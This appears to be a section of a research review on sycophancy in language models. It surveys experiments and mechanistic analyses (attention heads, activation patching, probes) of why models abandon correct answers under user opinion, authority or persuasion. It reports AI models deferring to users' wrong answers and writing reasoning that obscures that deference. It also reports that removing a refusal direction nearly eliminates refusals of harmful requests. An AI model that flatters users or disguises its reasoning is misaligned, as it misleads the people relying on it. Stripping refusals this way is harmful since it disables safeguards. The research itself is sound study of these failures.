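Other experiments on base models disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, and another whose authors concluded that base models "barely cave". It also explains why the rate of changed answers may be the wrong measure. Let $c$ be the model's initial preference for its own answer over the user's, in logits, and $w$ the weight it gives to the user's claim. The answer changes if

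$$w > c$$

Suppose $w$ is 2 both before and after post-training, while $c$ rises from 1 to 3 because the post-trained model is more confident. The base model gives in and the post-trained model does not, although both give the user's claim the same weight. The rate at which user pressure overturns correct answers can therefore fall after training even if the model's tendency to defer has not changed.

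### Reasoning reduces sycophancy and can disguise it

Feng and colleagues asked six models about 3,000 questions with right answers, either demanding a direct answer or telling the model to think step by step. Some prompts presented a wrong answer as the user's own view, and others attributed it to a Stanford professor. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong answer.

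| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a great deal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to the user about twice as often when it reasoned. In a smaller test with 100 questions, asking that model "Are you sure?" also lowered its accuracy more with reasoning (from 88 to 60 per cent) than without it (from 81 to 75 per cent).

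The rates in the table count only changes to the user's suggested answer, so they leave out cases where the model switched to a third answer. Llama did this in 31 per cent of cases when it reasoned after hearing the user's opinion, compared with 4 per cent without reasoning. Feng and colleagues regard these changes as independent thinking, but instability could equally explain them.

When reasoning failed to prevent sycophancy, the written steps often obscured what had happened. On questions with right answers, the model most often wrote reasoning that supported another option, or none, and then chose the user's answer. In one maths problem, Qwen calculated 2, which was not among the options, and then chose the user's 12.5 without explanation. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact.

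Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, which goes further than the evidence. A model that can't solve a problem may use the only hint it has. They classified errors only in reasoning chains that ended in agreement with the user, so they can't show how often the same errors occur when nobody suggests an answer.

They also used the tuned lens to track the model's preference between the original answer and the suggested one. In Qwen, neither option had a clear lead in the early and middle layers. Before the model had written anything, its later layers favoured the original answer if the prompt was neutral and leaned towards the suggested one if the prompt contained an opinion. Merely instructing the model to reason weakened that lean, even at the first output token.

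For a further analysis, the researchers chose layers where these shifts were early and prominent and where a suitable sparse autoencoder was available. These were layer 23 of 28 in Qwen (relative depth 0.82), layer 20 of 42 in Gemma (0.48) and layer 19 of 32 in Llama (0.59). Wang and colleagues also put the turning point in Llama at layer 19, although they used a different lens.

As the reasoning continued, the preference moved steadily towards the user's answer in examples where reasoning induced sycophancy, and away from it where reasoning corrected sycophancy. Feng and colleagues conclude that the outcome is not fixed at the start. However, they had sorted the examples by their final answers with and without reasoning, so each group's final preference followed from how it was selected. The gradual change is still informative because it suggests that the reasoning contributed to the outcome.

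### Training models to be warm

Post-training unrelated to facts can also affect how models treat a user's mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations in which the replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

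The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, even when the user expressed no opinion. (The abstract describes increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) When users stated a wrong belief, the gap between warm and original models was 11 points. Most of that gap was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the user's belief added a smaller amount.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself was the cause. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models scored about the same as the original models on MMLU, except for the smallest, Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points. This suggests that warmth training mostly left their knowledge intact and changed how they used it in open-ended answers.

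The effect on refusal is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused the harmful requests in AdvBench at similar rates, which suggests training can increase sycophancy without weakening refusal. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks. Both could be true if warm models still refuse plainly harmful requests but comply more often with disguised ones.

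### When changing an answer is reasonable

A user's statement is evidence, so a model that never changed its mind would be a poor reasoner. Suppose a question has four options and a user picks the right one with probability $r$, with the wrong ones equally likely otherwise. If the model favours A and the user says B, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{user says } B)}{P(B \mid \text{user says } B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{(1-r)/3}{r}$$

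Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, making A eight times as likely, and the user suggests B. If the user is right 60 per cent of the time, A is still 1.8 times as likely as B. If the user is right 80 per cent of the time, B becomes more likely and the model should switch, even if A happens to be correct. An experiment in which every suggestion is wrong would record that switch as sycophancy.

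Some results fit this account. Attributing the answer to a professor usually had more effect than presenting it as the user's own opinion. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models Feng and colleagues tested gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, perhaps because their confidence in it was lower. When Kumarappan and Mujoo had the impatient user repeat the claim until the message was as long as the jury's message, the rate of giving in rose only from 44 to 45.5 per cent, as expected if repetition adds no evidence.

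Other results are hard to explain as rational updating on what the user says. Near-nonsensical arguments should not overturn a confident answer, whichever channel they arrive through. The accuracy gap between warm and original models also grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, although sadness is not evidence about medicine or trivia. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work which found that models move further towards a user's belief than Bayesian reasoning allows.

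Separating progressive changes (wrong to right) from regressive ones (right to wrong) helps only if users are sometimes right. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the user contradicts every answer, offering the right one whenever the model was wrong. If the model switches to the user's answer 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it was right, it loses 240 correct answers and gains 60. Equal rates in both directions suggest that the model isn't using its own knowledge to judge the user's suggestion. A higher progressive rate is better but doesn't prove that the model weighs evidence properly, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

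Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for identifying sycophancy that doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct. A reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less well grounded, for example because the model stops examining a premise. A revision in response to new evidence doesn't count. The distinction is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the reply became less well grounded, and Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items.

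A better experiment would hold the evidence constant and vary only the social pressure. Researchers would first record the model's probabilities without a user's opinion. They would then state how often the user has been right on similar questions and make the suggestions correct at that rate. Finally, they would repeat each prompt with a user who is upset or invested in the answer, and with the same suggestion and track record attributed to an anonymous note. The shift in log-odds towards the suggested answer could then be split into parts:

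$$\text{shift} = a + b \ln\frac{3r}{1-r} + s \cdot (\text{social pressure})$$

A rational model with accurate probabilities would have $b = 1$ and $a = s = 0$. A positive $s$ would indicate deference, because the social pressure carries no information about the answer. Overconfidence would distort the comparison with Bayes' rule, but it would affect $s$ much less, since each question serves as its own control.

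### Why the answer does not show what the model encodes

Even this experiment would not show whether the model recalled the correct fact while agreeing with the user. Pressure doesn't change the weights, so asking the question again in a new conversation will usually bring back the right answer, but that shows only that the fact is still stored.

When a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, it may have failed to recall that answer or ranked it below the user's. It may also have been unsure from the start and followed the user's suggestion. Asking for the right answer later in the same conversation doesn't show which of these happened, because the model may recall it only then.

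Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe shows that the final vector favours the wrong answer, but the model could still encode the right one elsewhere. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the activations while the user's opinion is in the prompt.

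## Causal experiments: how a user's opinion changes the answer inside the model

Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give competing accounts of how a user's opinion changes the model's answer from right to wrong. In the first, the opinion overrides the model's learned knowledge late in the network. In the second, the opinion reaches the last token position before the model has selected an answer, and biases which answer it retrieves. Both studies swap activations between a run with the opinion and a run without it.

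### Wrong opinions, experts and grammatical person

Wang and colleagues put a user's opinion before each exam question, and the opinion named a wrong option picked at random. Seven open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

The researchers then added a sentence that presented the user as a beginner, moderately skilled or an expert. They report that this changed the rate by no more than 4.4 points in any model, though their appendix shows a range of 7.2 points for Pythia-6.9B. Grammatical person mattered more. Models agreed with an opinion 13.6 points less often on average when it belonged to someone else ("they believe").

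The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the wrong opinion.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
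| OPT-6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

The third-person columns fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models do not represent authority internally. All four instruction-tuned models agreed more often with an expert than with a beginner, by 6 to 11 points, as long as the expert was someone other than the user. The other three models showed no consistent pattern. Perhaps instruction-tuned models discount credentials that users claim for themselves.

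The internal evidence for the conclusion is also weak. At layer 32 of Llama, the average vectors for the three levels of expertise were very similar (cosine similarities of 0.90 to 1.00), while the average for prompts with an opinion but no claim of expertise pointed almost exactly the other way (-0.96 to -1.00). The researchers plotted these vectors with principal component analysis, which first subtracts the overall average. If they compared the averages after that step, with groups of equal size, the four averages must sum to zero:

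$$\mu_{\text{opinion only}} = -(\mu_{\text{beginner}} + \mu_{\text{intermediate}} + \mu_{\text{expert}})$$

Whenever three groups lie close together, the fourth has to point in the opposite direction. The fourth group's prompts also lacked the introductory sentence, which would be enough to separate them from the other three.

### The Decision Score

To find the layer where the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and turned the logits of the four options into a Decision Score. For an option $x$ with logit $l_x$,

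$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The favoured option scores 1 and the least favoured scores 0.

Suppose the lens gives the planet question a logit of 3 for A (Mercury), 4 for B (Venus, the user's choice), 1 for C and 0 for D. Then

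$$DS(A) = \frac{3-0}{4-0} = 0.75, \qquad DS(B) = \frac{4-0}{4-0} = 1$$

Dividing all four logits by ten leaves both scores unchanged but lowers the probability of B among the four options from 0.70 to 0.30. The score therefore shows which option leads, but not whether the lead is large enough to matter.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither answer had an advantage in layers 1 to 10. The plain and opinion runs separated between layers 16 and 19, and Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the shift came at layer 22.

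They also measured the KL divergence between the lens's output distributions for the two prompts at each layer. In Llama, the divergence stayed negligible through the middle of the network and, according to the text, peaked around layer 23. They infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representation.

The two stages could be a single change that appears in the Decision Score before it appears in the divergence. Suppose there are only two options, and the plain run favours A by as much as the opinion run favours B. The divergence is 0.005 if that lead is 0.1 logits and 3.9 if it is 4 logits, but the Decision Score is the same in both cases. A preference that forms at layer 19 and then only grows stronger would therefore produce a later rise in divergence.

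Wang and colleagues tried to confirm the cause by patching, replacing the vector at the layer where the two runs diverged most with its counterpart from the other run. Patching plain activations into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent, and patching opinion activations into the plain run raised it to 47 per cent. But they patched at layer 32, which they now give as the peak of the divergence. The published conference version contains the same discrepancy. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, where swapping vectors largely swaps one finished answer for another, so the test can't show that the late layers cause sycophancy.

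### Separating the opinion from the answer

When a user states an opinion, the vector at the last position may carry the opinion itself, a new answer, or both. Chen and colleagues separated these effects with a third run, in which the answer changes without anyone stating an opinion.

| Run | Helium (correct) | Hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D |
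| Deceptive | D | B | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B |
| Label-swapped | B | D | None | B |

The questions covered 15 exam subjects in science, medicine and engineering. Every prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter.

Chen and colleagues inserted the last-position vector from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, this patch had almost no effect up to layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, the effect began to rise at about layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, the last position therefore contains something that matters only when the user has stated an opinion.

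They call the earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. They place the boundary between the two at layer 17, where the median patching effect passes 0.1, but any threshold from 0.05 to 0.13 gives the same layer. The equivalent boundary is layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-it.

The plain and label-swapped prompts require the same knowledge about helium and differ only in the letter that labels it, so layer 17 is where the letter reaches the last position. The model could have retrieved the answer itself, helium, much earlier, at the tokens of the options.

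### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time to find out which heads affect the answer. From layer 17 upwards, mostly the same heads mattered in the deceptive and label-swapped runs (a correlation of 0.85). These answer retrieval heads seem to deliver whichever answer the model is going to give. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, because some heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, had an effect only when the prompt contained an opinion.

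Probes supported the distinction. Probes on the output of the opinion heads could decode the user's wrong answer in the deceptive run, but could not reliably decode the correct answer in either run. Probes on the output of the retrieval heads could decode the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run.

The researchers used only questions on which the model had given way to the user's opinion, so sycophancy started at 100 per cent. In Llama, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with their plain versions reduced it to 13.5 per cent. The signal was spread more widely in the other models, where replacing the outputs of ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6 per cent in Mistral and 23.0 per cent in Gemma.

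A cruder test is to remove a head altogether by setting its output to zero. In Llama, removing a single opinion head raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44 points, while accuracy in the plain run fell by at most 6. The gains were smaller in Mistral (up to 16 points) and Gemma (up to 18), with similar drops in the plain run. Random damage would be unlikely to restore so many right answers while leaving plain accuracy nearly unchanged, although almost any disturbance could raise deceptive accuracy a little, since it starts at zero on these questions.

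The opinion heads may carry something closer to a pointer than to an answer. Chen and colleagues took two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied a head's output from the first to the second. Copying a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. If an opinion head encodes something like "the answer this user named", its output would mean little in a conversation where the user named something else.

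### Described opinions, free-form answers and bare doubt

A head that only copied the letter B from the user's sentence would pass most of the tests so far. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the format in three ways and checked whether the same early heads still mattered. The table shows their results for Llama. The first three rows each compare a new format with the original. The last row compares a conversation where the user only expresses doubt with the one in the second row, where the user proposes another answer.

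| New format | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with free-form answers | 0.85 | 8 |
| User corrects the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| User describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| User only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third row, a user who favoured hydrogen described it as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The description shared no content words with the option and did not mention its letter, so the heads cannot simply be matching tokens. A separate test of copying on random sequences gave the same result.

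Some heads that did not promote a user's proposed answer became important when the user expressed doubt without proposing one. Several of these heads encoded the model's original, correct answer after the challenge. Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress this answer, which allows the model to choose another option. The patching result is consistent with this, but measuring whether the heads' outputs lower the original answer's logit would test it more directly.

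The evidence on doubt comes mainly from Llama, which abandoned 38.6 per cent of its answers under this pressure. Mistral abandoned 10.7 per cent. Gemma abandoned 0.8 per cent, which left only 12 usable questions, too few to study its heads.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also studied conversations in which the user disputes a first answer. They trained probes on the outputs of single heads in Gemma-3 and compared the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy with the 32 that predicted it worst. The best predictors attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, while the worst attended more evenly. The later part contains the user's disagreement, but it is also the most recent text, so heads that always favour nearby tokens would show the same pattern. Steering provides better evidence that the best predictors matter. According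 to Chen and colleagues' summary, steering these heads reduced the number of reversals.

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had earlier searched for the attention heads that make a model yield when a user says "I don't think that's right". It used path patching, which swaps only what a component sends along a particular route, not its whole output, and then switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages. The 64 most influential heads serve a similar purpose to those Chen and colleagues found for bare doubt, but nobody has compared the two sets in one model.

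### Persuasive text and the attention of single heads

Users often argue for a wrong answer instead of just stating it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 489 factual questions. The user argued for a wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion, then listed the options. These appeals overturned 34 per cent of correct answers in Gemma-3-12B and 63 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, and the other two models fell in between, even though all four had been told to put accuracy before agreement.

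The researchers then restored one component at a time from the run without the appeal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head. Each of the other models also had one or two such "decision heads", at relative depths of about 0.55 to 0.67.

These heads appear to copy an option rather than choose one. Restoring only where the head in Llama attended, without changing the content it picked up, recovered 42 of the 47 points. Sun and colleagues then looked for what directs this attention and found that a single number per option explains much of it. They project the option's vector $r_j$ onto a direction $u$ to get a score $s_j = u \cdot r_j$, and the head's attention to two options $i$ and $j$ is then roughly in the ratio

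$$\frac{\text{attention to } i}{\text{attention to } j} \approx e^{c\,(s_i - s_j)}$$

with $c$ as a positive number that is the same for all options in a prompt. Take $c = 2$. If the correct option scores 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, the head attends to the correct option about 7.4 times as much. An appeal that raises the wrong option's score to 2 reverses the preference, and the head now attends to the wrong option about 2.7 times as much. The fact itself need not have changed anywhere. When the researchers raised an option's score artificially, the models did choose it more often.

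Heads several layers earlier change these scores. To find them, Sun and colleagues replaced the key words of an appeal with anonymous ones and copied activations between the two versions. The heads that had an effect attended to the key words, and their influence on the answer mostly disappeared when the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed. This shows that the earlier heads affect the answer mainly by changing the decision heads' attention.

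This chain resembles the one Chen and colleagues describe, but the signal takes a different route. In the persuasion study, it changes the options' vectors, while the opinion heads write to the last position. Word order may explain the difference. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an appeal that comes before the options can change their vectors, but an opinion that comes after them cannot.

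### Whether authority erases the right answer

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that authority had a large effect, whereas Wang and colleagues had found almost none. Joswin and colleagues added a hint after the answer options in medical licensing exam questions, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". They kept the wrong answer the same and changed the person's title from first-year student to third-year student, chief resident and physician.

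A physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B-it. The paper describes these as questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, but it also gives a baseline of about 60 per cent, so it is unclear which questions the percentages cover. Hints from people with less senior titles had less effect. Among the questions selected for Gemma's probe analysis, hints from a chief resident overturned 291 answers, those from a third-year student 117 and those from a first-year student 68.

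Joswin and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang and colleagues to the use of real professional titles, experts matched to the subject, and the third person. The third-person results in the earlier table support the last explanation. The position of the claim in the prompt probably contributes too. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, with the wording unchanged, raised sycophancy by 2.6 to 9.9 points in all five models tested.

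Joswin and colleagues claim that authority erases the correct answer at one critical late layer. They defined this as the first layer from which the logit lens consistently puts the hinted answer ahead by at least 0.05. It was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen.

In Llama and Gemma, these are exactly the layers where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins, even when the prompt contains no opinion. The critical layer therefore seems to be where these models make any lettered answer readable. The signal that selects the new answer arrives over several earlier layers, but the answer itself appears at the critical layer, which can make sycophancy look confined to a single layer.

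The evidence for erasure comes from probes. Joswin and colleagues trained them to identify the correct letter on prompts without a hint, then tested them on prompts with one. On questions where Gemma adopted the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But in the training prompts, the correct letter was nearly always the one the model was about to produce, so a probe that had learned to read the upcoming answer would show the same drop. Training a new probe on the hinted prompts would be a better test of whether the model still represents the correct answer.

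One of the paper's examples is also evidence against erasure. When asked about a diabetic patient, Gemma reasoned correctly, with and without the physician's hint, that the urine would have a low pH and low bicarbonate. With the hint, however, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. The model still had the knowledge but didn't use it when choosing an answer.

In a steering test, the researchers computed the difference that the hint made to each question's vector at the critical layer and added it to the vector from the run without a hint:

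$$h^{\text{baseline}} + \big(h^{\text{physician}} - h^{\text{baseline}}\big) = h^{\text{physician}}$$

This is activation patching under another name. It changed 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted one, so most of the hint's effect had already reached the last position by that layer. Using the average difference over all questions changed at most 7 per cent, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for trusting an authority. But hints for different questions name different letters, and averaging largely cancels the information about which letter was named. A general direction could exist and still have no visible effect without that information.

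### Heads shared with lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a model notices the user's error. He ranked the attention heads of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters by how differently they respond to wrong and correct user opinions, and again by how differently they respond to false and true statements. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40 to 87 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of the top 32 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Unrelated contrasts such as sentiment also produced four to seven times the chance overlap, so part of the overlap is not specific to user error and false statements.

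These heads have the opposite effect to opinion heads. When Pandey silenced them in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent. He concludes that they carry a signal that the statement is wrong, which normally helps the model avoid agreeing with it, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but still agrees. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing wrong opinions with correct ones is likely to find heads that track truth. They instead compared an opinion with no opinion, which finds heads that carry what the user said.

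The two findings are compatible, since a model could receive both signals and follow the user's opinion when that signal is stronger. Silencing the heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy in judging statements (69 per cent before and 70 after), which is harder to explain, because accuracy should have fallen if the model detects falsehood through these heads. Other heads may compensate, or the silenced heads may matter only for how the model responds to a user. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50 per cent both times. If the task was to label statements true or false, that is no better than guessing, so accuracy had no room to fall.

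### Which models and questions the experiments cover

Nearly all the detailed results come from open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In Pandey's smaller models, switching off the shared heads had a clear effect, but this test failed at 70 billion parameters, possibly because more components do the same job. A much larger model may therefore have no compact equivalent of the handful of opinion heads in an 8-billion-parameter model.

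The questions are also highly selected. Of the questions that Llama reliably answered correctly, Chen and colleagues kept only the 32.8 per cent on which a wrong opinion changed its answer. If several wrong opinions did so, they used the one with the strongest effect. For their patching experiments, Sun and colleagues started with the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly, and kept 277 of 1,179 combinations of question and appeal for Llama.

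Testing only questions where the user's opinion changed the model's answer makes patching easier to interpret, because there is always a changed answer to restore. It doesn't show why the model kept the correct answer on the other questions. On those, the opinion heads might carry the opinion just as strongly but be outweighed by stronger support for the correct answer, or they might barely respond. In the persuasion study, the decision head continued to copy the correct option whenever the model kept its answer, but that would happen in either case. Measuring the opinion heads on these questions would show which explanation is right, and the existing prompts would be enough.

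Most experiments also end after the model answers with a single letter. Feng and colleagues found that a model that reasons before it answers can change its preference along the way. The user's opinion can also have a further effect at each new token.

### Late override or early bias

For the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, the published layer numbers fit together better than the accounts built on them.

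| Layer (of 32) | Relative depth | What happens at the last position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.38 | The opinion begins to affect the answer | Chen and colleagues |
| 17 | 0.53 | The letter of the answer arrives | Chen and colleagues |
| 17 | 0.53 | The hinted answer takes a lasting lead | Joswin and colleagues |
| 19 | 0.59 | The user's answer becomes dominant | Wang and colleagues |
| 23 | 0.72 | Outputs with and without the opinion differ most, according to the text | Wang and colleagues |

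If late layers overrode a fact that the model had already retrieved, the logit lens should show the right answer rising and then falling. Neither study found this pattern in Llama, but the lens could miss an earlier preference encoded in some other form, so this evidence alone would not rule out an override.

The label-swapped run is more decisive because it shows that the opinion has an effect about five layers before the letter of any answer reaches the last position, which a purely late override can't explain. Replacing four early heads removes most of the sycophancy in Llama, and the model usually returns to the right answer, so the later layers can evidently still produce that answer once the early signal is gone. These results favour early bias, at least for lettered questions on which the model adopted the user's opinion. The base version of the model already has most of the same heads,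 so post-training did not create the mechanism from nothing.

The model may still recall the fact even if the opinion biases it early. When the opinion comes after the question and the options, it cannot change the vectors at those earlier tokens at any layer, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Whatever the model has worked out there about helium or a diabetic patient remains, and the opinion can change only what later positions take from those vectors. The hint always came last in Joswin and colleagues' prompts, so it could not have completely erased that information.

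When the opinion comes first, as in Wang and colleagues' prompts, it could also affect how the model processes the question. The persuasion study offers some evidence that the right answer remains available even then. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction that changed only where the decision heads attend, using information already in the vectors those heads read. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, and it left at least 95 per cent of previously correct answers unchanged when there was no persuasive appeal. This does not prove that the model still marks the right option as correct, because the correction might partly have learned to avoid whichever option the user promoted, which would also raise accuracy.

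Free-form questions would test the effect on recall more directly, because the model has to extract the fact from what it has gathered about the subject instead of selecting a letter. Chen and colleagues showed that largely the same opinion heads matter for trivia questions, but they did not report which layer the recalled fact reaches the last position in, with or without an opinion. So far, the evidence that an opinion biases recall comes mainly from experiments in which the prompt already contained the right answer.

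## Facts, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy compared in the same models

Du and colleagues studied facts, truthfulness and refusal in the same models, which removes one reason published depths differ. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the released instruct models, and with versions given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a public dataset.

### Facts before and after post-training

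To locate facts, Du and colleagues patched activations between true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt gave four labelled examples, then the statement, then "This statement is:". The researchers copied the vector at one layer and one token from the true run into the false run and measured the answer:

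$$M = \ln \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Repeating this at every layer and token produced a map for each pair. They averaged the maps over all pairs in a dataset, set values in the lower half of the range to zero, and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1.

Patching had an effect at the subject, the object and the last token. For both Llama and Mistral, the maps for the base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. One dataset contained facts taken from the SFT data. On that dataset, the maps for Llama's base and SFT versions correlated at 0.997, so the locations stayed the same even for facts that post-training had covered.

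The correlation is high enough that strong effects can't have moved far, even though a map that is mostly zeros could produce a high correlation too easily. For example, suppose a map covers 32 layers and 12 tokens, and patching has its full effect in 36 of the 384 cells and none elsewhere. If post-training added one full-effect cell, the correlation would be 0.985. If each of the three important tokens gained one layer, it would be 0.957. However, a new location with less than half the maximum effect would not appear on the map.

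It is less clear that the maps show where facts are stored. In the lowest layers, the vector at the city's name holds little besides the name, so copying it has mostly the same effect as replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" in the statement. Any model that judges these statements correctly would show an effect there, regardless of which weights store the geography. The maps show that base and post-trained models pass the information along the same route, which is a weaker claim than the one Du and colleagues make about storage.

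Du and colleagues also patched vectors between the base and post-trained versions of a model. Patching from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The failures could instead occur because post-trained vectors also carry information about how to reply, which disrupts the base model.

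### The truthfulness direction and the refusal direction

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between true and false statements. They used it as a probe, training on five topics and testing on a sixth. The base model's direction classified the instruct model's vectors about as well as the instruct model's own direction did, differing by at most 3.8 percentage points in Llama. The base direction was also just as effective for steering the instruct model. Averaged over each topic, it moved answers 66 to 90 per cent of the possible distance between "FALSE" and "TRUE", compared with 62 to 88 per cent for the instruct model's own direction.

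The refusal direction transferred poorly. Du and colleagues computed a direction in each version of Llama from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested each direction in the instruct model on 100 new requests of each kind. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
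|---|---|---|
| None (no intervention) | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| SFT model | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

Token positions may explain part of this contrast. The most effective direction came from the fourth token from the end in the base model and from the last token in the instruct model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that chat models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the end of the prompt, so the two directions may capture different things. But in Gemma-2-9B, both directions came from the last token, and removing the base direction still lowered refusals only from 98 to 87 per cent.

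One exception was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Removing the base direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction did (4 per cent), though Du and colleagues count this model as a failed transfer. Another was the Llama SFT model, which refused 85 per cent of harmless requests when the base direction was added. Post-training seems to change the refusal direction a lot in some models and little in others.

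### Newer does not mean shallower

These results support the common view that models learn refusal later than facts. Factual knowledge and a representation of truth exist before post-training and survive it largely unchanged, while the direction that controls refusal in the finished model mostly forms during post-training. The results don't show which behaviour occupies the earlier layers, because comparing the base and instruct versions would reveal a change whether post-training created a new direction at layer 3 or at layer 28.

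In Llama, Du and colleagues used a search to select layer 11 of 32 for refusal in all three versions of the model. They chose layer 12 for truthfulness based on the patching maps. Post-training changed the refusal direction and preserved the truthfulness direction, but the two are only one layer apart, at relative depths of 0.34 and 0.38. Because Du and colleagues chose the layers by different criteria, these results can't prove that the depths are equal, but they don't suggest that refusal is shallower.

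Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a refusal direction from an instruct model was effective in its base model. If so, the base model's later layers can already turn such a signal into a refusal, and post-training mainly has to supply the signal.

### How far a truthfulness direction reaches

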